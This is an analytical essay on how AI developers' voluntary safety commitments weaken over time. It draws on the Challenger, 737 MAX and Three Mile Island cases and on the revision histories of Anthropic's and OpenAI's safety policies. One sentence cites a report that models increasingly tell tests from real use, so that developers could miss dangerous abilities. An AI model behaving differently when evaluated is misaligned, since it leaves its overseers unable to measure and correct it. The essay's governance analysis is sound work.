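*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies and stresses that the burden of proof had reversed. Engineers had once needed to show that a launch was safe, but under pressure from a schedule that had already slipped, people who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe.

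The engineers could not show this, although supporting data existed. Participants in the teleconference concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also included the flights without damage, and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

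The shuttle's record of 24 flights without losing a crew was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Even if every launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been about 38 per cent (0.96²⁴).

Vaughan concluded that the managers who approved the Challenger launch followed NASA's procedures and believed it was safe. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives. If she is right, tougher penalties would have done little to stop them, because a penalty deters people only from risks they know they are taking.

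### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how outside oversight can weaken as well. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing put larger engines on the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Keeping the 737 also let airlines avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

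MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and its engineers judged each change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings led MCAS to force down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check the design, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety analysis and certification on its behalf. Barkett and colleagues describe how, after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust had become a substitute for independent checks. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

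After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed MCAS. The agency still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on MCAS, and the second crash came before the fix was ready.

### Four mechanisms, and how well they fit AI

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and look for them in AI companies. Their third historical case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where operators did not realise that a valve had stuck open. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had written a memo about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

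| Mechanism | How it weakens a standard | Clearest case | Suggested counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | People who want to delay must prove that there is a danger | Challenger | Competing companies, and rivalry with China, make testing look like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | People take the absence of disaster as proof of safety | Challenger | An uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next model |
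| Blocked information | People who know of a problem cannot reach those who decide | Three Mile Island | Safety teams report their findings but cannot stop a release |
| Weakened outside oversight | The overseer comes to rely on the company's own checks | 737 MAX | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence that AI companies are under production pressure is strong, since their own chief executives have said so. The evidence of false assurance is more mixed. Developers test each new model rather than relying only on the record of the last one, but they may trust the tests too much. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

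Barkett and colleagues' evidence of blocked information comes largely from researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products before safety. These accounts deserve attention, but people who felt heard had less reason to leave or complain. The account of oversight fits AI companies, which run most of the checks on themselves. But the FAA was once a strong regulator and then weakened, while no public body has ever certified frontier models the way the FAA certified aircraft, so AI companies may have started in the position that Boeing drifted into.

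A more basic limitation, which Barkett and colleagues accept, is that the historical cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They chose famous disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. Nearly every business faces deadlines and has departments that communicate badly, so to estimate the danger, someone would also have to study organisations that faced the same pressures and had no disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways. The review shows that drift is widespread, so most of it presumably does not end in catastrophe.

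AI also has no agreed standard to deviate from. An inspector can measure an eroded O-ring against the original design, but nobody knows exactly how a safe frontier model should behave in every test. The closest thing to a standard is the companies' own promises, so a company could erode it by breaking a promise or by rewriting one.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of whether companies keep their promises. The researchers scored the 16 companies that had signed the White House's 2023 commitments, seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 specific actions and gave a company one point for each action that its own published documents showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently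 scored every company, agreed on about 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

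| Promised action | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test models for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did best where the promise suited their interests. All of them reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. They did worst at showing how they protected model weights from theft. The average score for this was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that does not fit its own list of scores.)

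These figures measure published evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep their weight security private. Some that scored zero may have had excellent security. Other points were too easy to earn. Most companies received full marks for watermarking sound and images, many of them because they did not make models that produced either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company would have taken it anyway or had done other things that undermined it.

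The study looked at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether companies were becoming more or less faithful to their promises. It does show that the White House had created no way to find out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to publish it, for example in a report six months after signing. The White House Accord of 2026 is an improvement because it has dates and auditors, but it does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings.

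### Promises in Seoul

Companies made stronger commitments around the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twenty eventually signed them. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a document, and the companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to do so. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one by that November. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, names six companies without one, among them the French developer Mistral. It separately lists IBM, which had only summarised its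 existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices. Including those two would also bring the total to eight.

Twelve companies published frameworks, including most of the leading American developers. So a promise without any penalty changed what many companies disclosed, probably including most of the developers whose models were most dangerous. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and gave them low scores. They found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, because they based their criteria on risk management in industries with decades of practice.

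### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and other developers adopted similar policies within months. The policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

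The company has revised the policy many times since. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows changes in both directions.

| Date | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments instead of three; signs that a model could copy itself lead to more tests, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The company must make a positive case that a model is well below the danger level |
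| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| February 2026 | No promise to pause whatever rivals do | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| April 2026 | – | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
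| July 2026 | Only 200 or more staff must see the complete risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | The company must disclose in general terms when it has cut material from a public report |

The May 2025 change looks awkward because Anthropic first applied the security standard that same month. The company argued that the few insiders able to steal a model did not much affect the risks the standard addressed. That may be correct, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had learned something about the danger or had found the original rule too hard to meet.

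The rewrite of February 2026 was much larger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to hold back in line with the industry-wide standard only in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
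- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation where models of competition predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but makes no promise.

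The burden of proof has also changed. Anthropic's old policy required it to have its safeguards ready before it went ahead. Under the new policy, a promised delay depends on clear or strong evidence about rivals that try to keep their work secret. This resembles the change at NASA, where a delay came to require proof that engineers did not have.

### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that large language models were little more than chatbots when it wrote the first policy, and that it had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. It reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but these tests do not show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials have been inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

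Anthropic also says that governments moved slowly and that no company can implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

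A company that made promises when it knew less has a good reason to change how it tests its models. Anthropic found, for example, that assessments every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. This reason is less convincing for changing the promise to pause. Competition was foreseeable in 2023, and Anthropic says it recognised then that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It had hoped that governments would act by the time it needed them to, and later learned that they had not.

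Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while less careful rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had required a pause. A company that can revise its policy whenever the policy is about to require a sacrifice has made a weak commitment, whatever its intentions. On the other hand, Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. It says it rejected this option, and when a company openly abandons a promise, governments at least know that they cannot rely on it.

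The old policy also did some good before Anthropic weakened it. The company credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and began using those filters in May 2025. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require similar safety frameworks, so some of what began as a voluntary commitment is now law.

### How OpenAI's policy changed

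OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar history. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company would not release a model it rated above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 revision allows it to release a model with "High" capability if safeguards sufficiently reduce the danger. The two rules are less different than they sound, because the old rating already took safeguards into account. OpenAI also removed the risk of mass persuasion from the framework and said it would address this through other policies.

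In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

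These conditions make it harder to use the clause as a pretext, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. But standards can still fall in steps. If one developer weakens its safeguards, a second can weaken its own while keeping them slightly better than the first's, and a third can then point to both. Each could truthfully say it had added little to the existing danger.

OpenAI moved in the other direction in 2026, partly because of the Hugging Face breach in July and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the framework's highest level of hacking ability. The company began to rewrite the framework and paused some of its training, Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also expanded its monitoring of models, which required about 20 per cent extra computing, according to Constantin (2026)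 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said that the model would need stronger safeguards.

In the same period, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this, saying the team still existed. A company can tighten its written rules while weakening the group that applies them. It can also reorganise that group without weakening it, and an outsider would struggle to tell which had happened.

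### Learning, drifting or retreating

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company that revises its safety commitments is learning or drifting. A learning company's revisions should follow new information about safety and make its danger thresholds more precise or stricter. A drifting company's revisions should follow competitive events, make the language more permissive, and entrench exceptions for competition. They leave this test to future research.

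The histories of the two policies partly fit both patterns. OpenAI tightened its policy in August 2026 after an accident and a worrying test result, which fits learning. The growth of clauses about competitors fits drift. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026, competition had become the reason for the policy's basic structure. OpenAI added its own clause about competitors in 2025.

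Applying the test properly would be difficult, because one revision can have several causes. Anthropic cited inconclusive safety tests, slow governments and competition in its rewrite. Researchers would also need to decide whether a looser pause rule outweighs better public reporting, and people could reasonably disagree about this.

The normalisation of deviance doesn't explain the rewrite very well either. NASA's managers did not realise how far they had moved from the original standard, whereas Anthropic knew what it was giving up and published its reasons. The rewrite looks more like a deliberate retreat in a social dilemma, where a company stops promising to be careful on its own because it expects others not to follow.

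Drift and retreat need different remedies. Independent reviewers can help a company that is drifting, because they may notice what its staff have come to accept. They can do little for a company that already understands the danger but fears losing to its rivals. Such a company needs some assurance that its rivals will also hold back, which is why Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies judge the safety of all frontier developers.

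California's SB 53 only partly addresses either problem, because large developers can loosen the frameworks it holds them to if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also covers its SB 53 duties in a separate document, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

### Dissent and its limits

Employees are often the first to notice that a standard is slipping. In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger, so his superior signed it instead. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the investigators what had happened, and reinstated him only when members of Congress objected.

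Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that companies go beyond permitting safety objections by recording them formally, answering them in writing and passing them up a chain of command separate from the managers who face the deadline. They also want a safety organisation with the power to stop a release, and a requirement for positive evidence of safety at each stage.

Anthropic's policy includes some protections of this kind. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and give its board a summary every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI used such agreements until 2024, when it emerged that departing staff who refused to sign risked losing their shares. The company then released former employees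 from the agreements. Anthropic's promises about dissent are part of a policy that it has revised often, so they could change too.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

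The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A developer has to protect information that would help a thief or a rival, and an evaluator needs staff to tell it things the company would rather keep private. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, whether anyone had approved it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. Without that information, the researchers' colleagues may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible, even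 if OpenAI acted for the reasons it gave.

### What the law protects

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of this law. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

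SB 53's protections have gaps. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify, and the law's list of people who can receive a protected disclosure does not include journalists or private evaluators. If the dispute at OpenAI was about contact with METR, SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if their concerns were sound. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. From inside, drift often looks like more hurried testing, and an employee who notices only that may not meet this standard.

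The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect people who go to the press if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would give AI workers federal whistleblower protection, including for reports of dangers that break no existing law.

Legal protection mostly works after retaliation has happened. A court can award a dismissed researcher compensation or reinstatement, but it cannot make a manager take the original warning seriously. Legal protection may still encourage others to speak up, and a report to the attorney general can bring in someone with the power to act.

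### Ethics teams without authority

Staff with formal responsibility for safety can also find that their work changes little. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied this in *Minimum Viable Ethics* by interviewing 26 people who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. The interviewees included engineers, managers and researchers, and their work ranged from measuring bias to trying to make systems misbehave.

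Some of the companies had well-developed procedures that required product teams to submit documents and pass an ethics review before release, much as they did for privacy and security. Ethics staff also built fairness measurements into the software engineers used to test new features. In several firms these checks began as voluntary and became compulsory once senior managers supported them, so a new standard had taken hold, at least formally.

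Yet product teams usually decided what to do with the results. The ethics staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because measuring it didn't delay anyone. One applied scientist, at a company with clearly defined ethics guidelines, joined a major product three months before release and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

The researchers call this gap between procedures and results "decoupling". It had several causes. Product managers had targets for the next few weeks or months, while the harms that worried ethics staff were distant and hard to express in money. Ethics staff depended on the support of particular executives, and several lost their jobs in layoffs. Some also accepted their limited role and thought that product managers should make the final decision, because product managers also had to weigh usefulness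 and cost. An earlier interview study, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), also found that ethics workers had to rely on personal influence, often at some risk to their careers.

The interviews took place between February and July 2023 at firms that mainly sold business software or ran social media, so the findings may not apply to safety teams at frontier developers today. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and recommendations, and heard little from the product managers on the other side. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that safety concerns can stop work at a frontier developer, at least after a serious accident.

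The study also found that ethics staff were most successful at persuading product teams when they could present a problem as a matter of legal compliance, a fault in the product or a looming public scandal. Even the prospect of regulation gave them an argument that colleagues with deadlines had to take seriously. But concerns rarely became a priority if no existing or likely law covered them and they did not make the product worse for many users.
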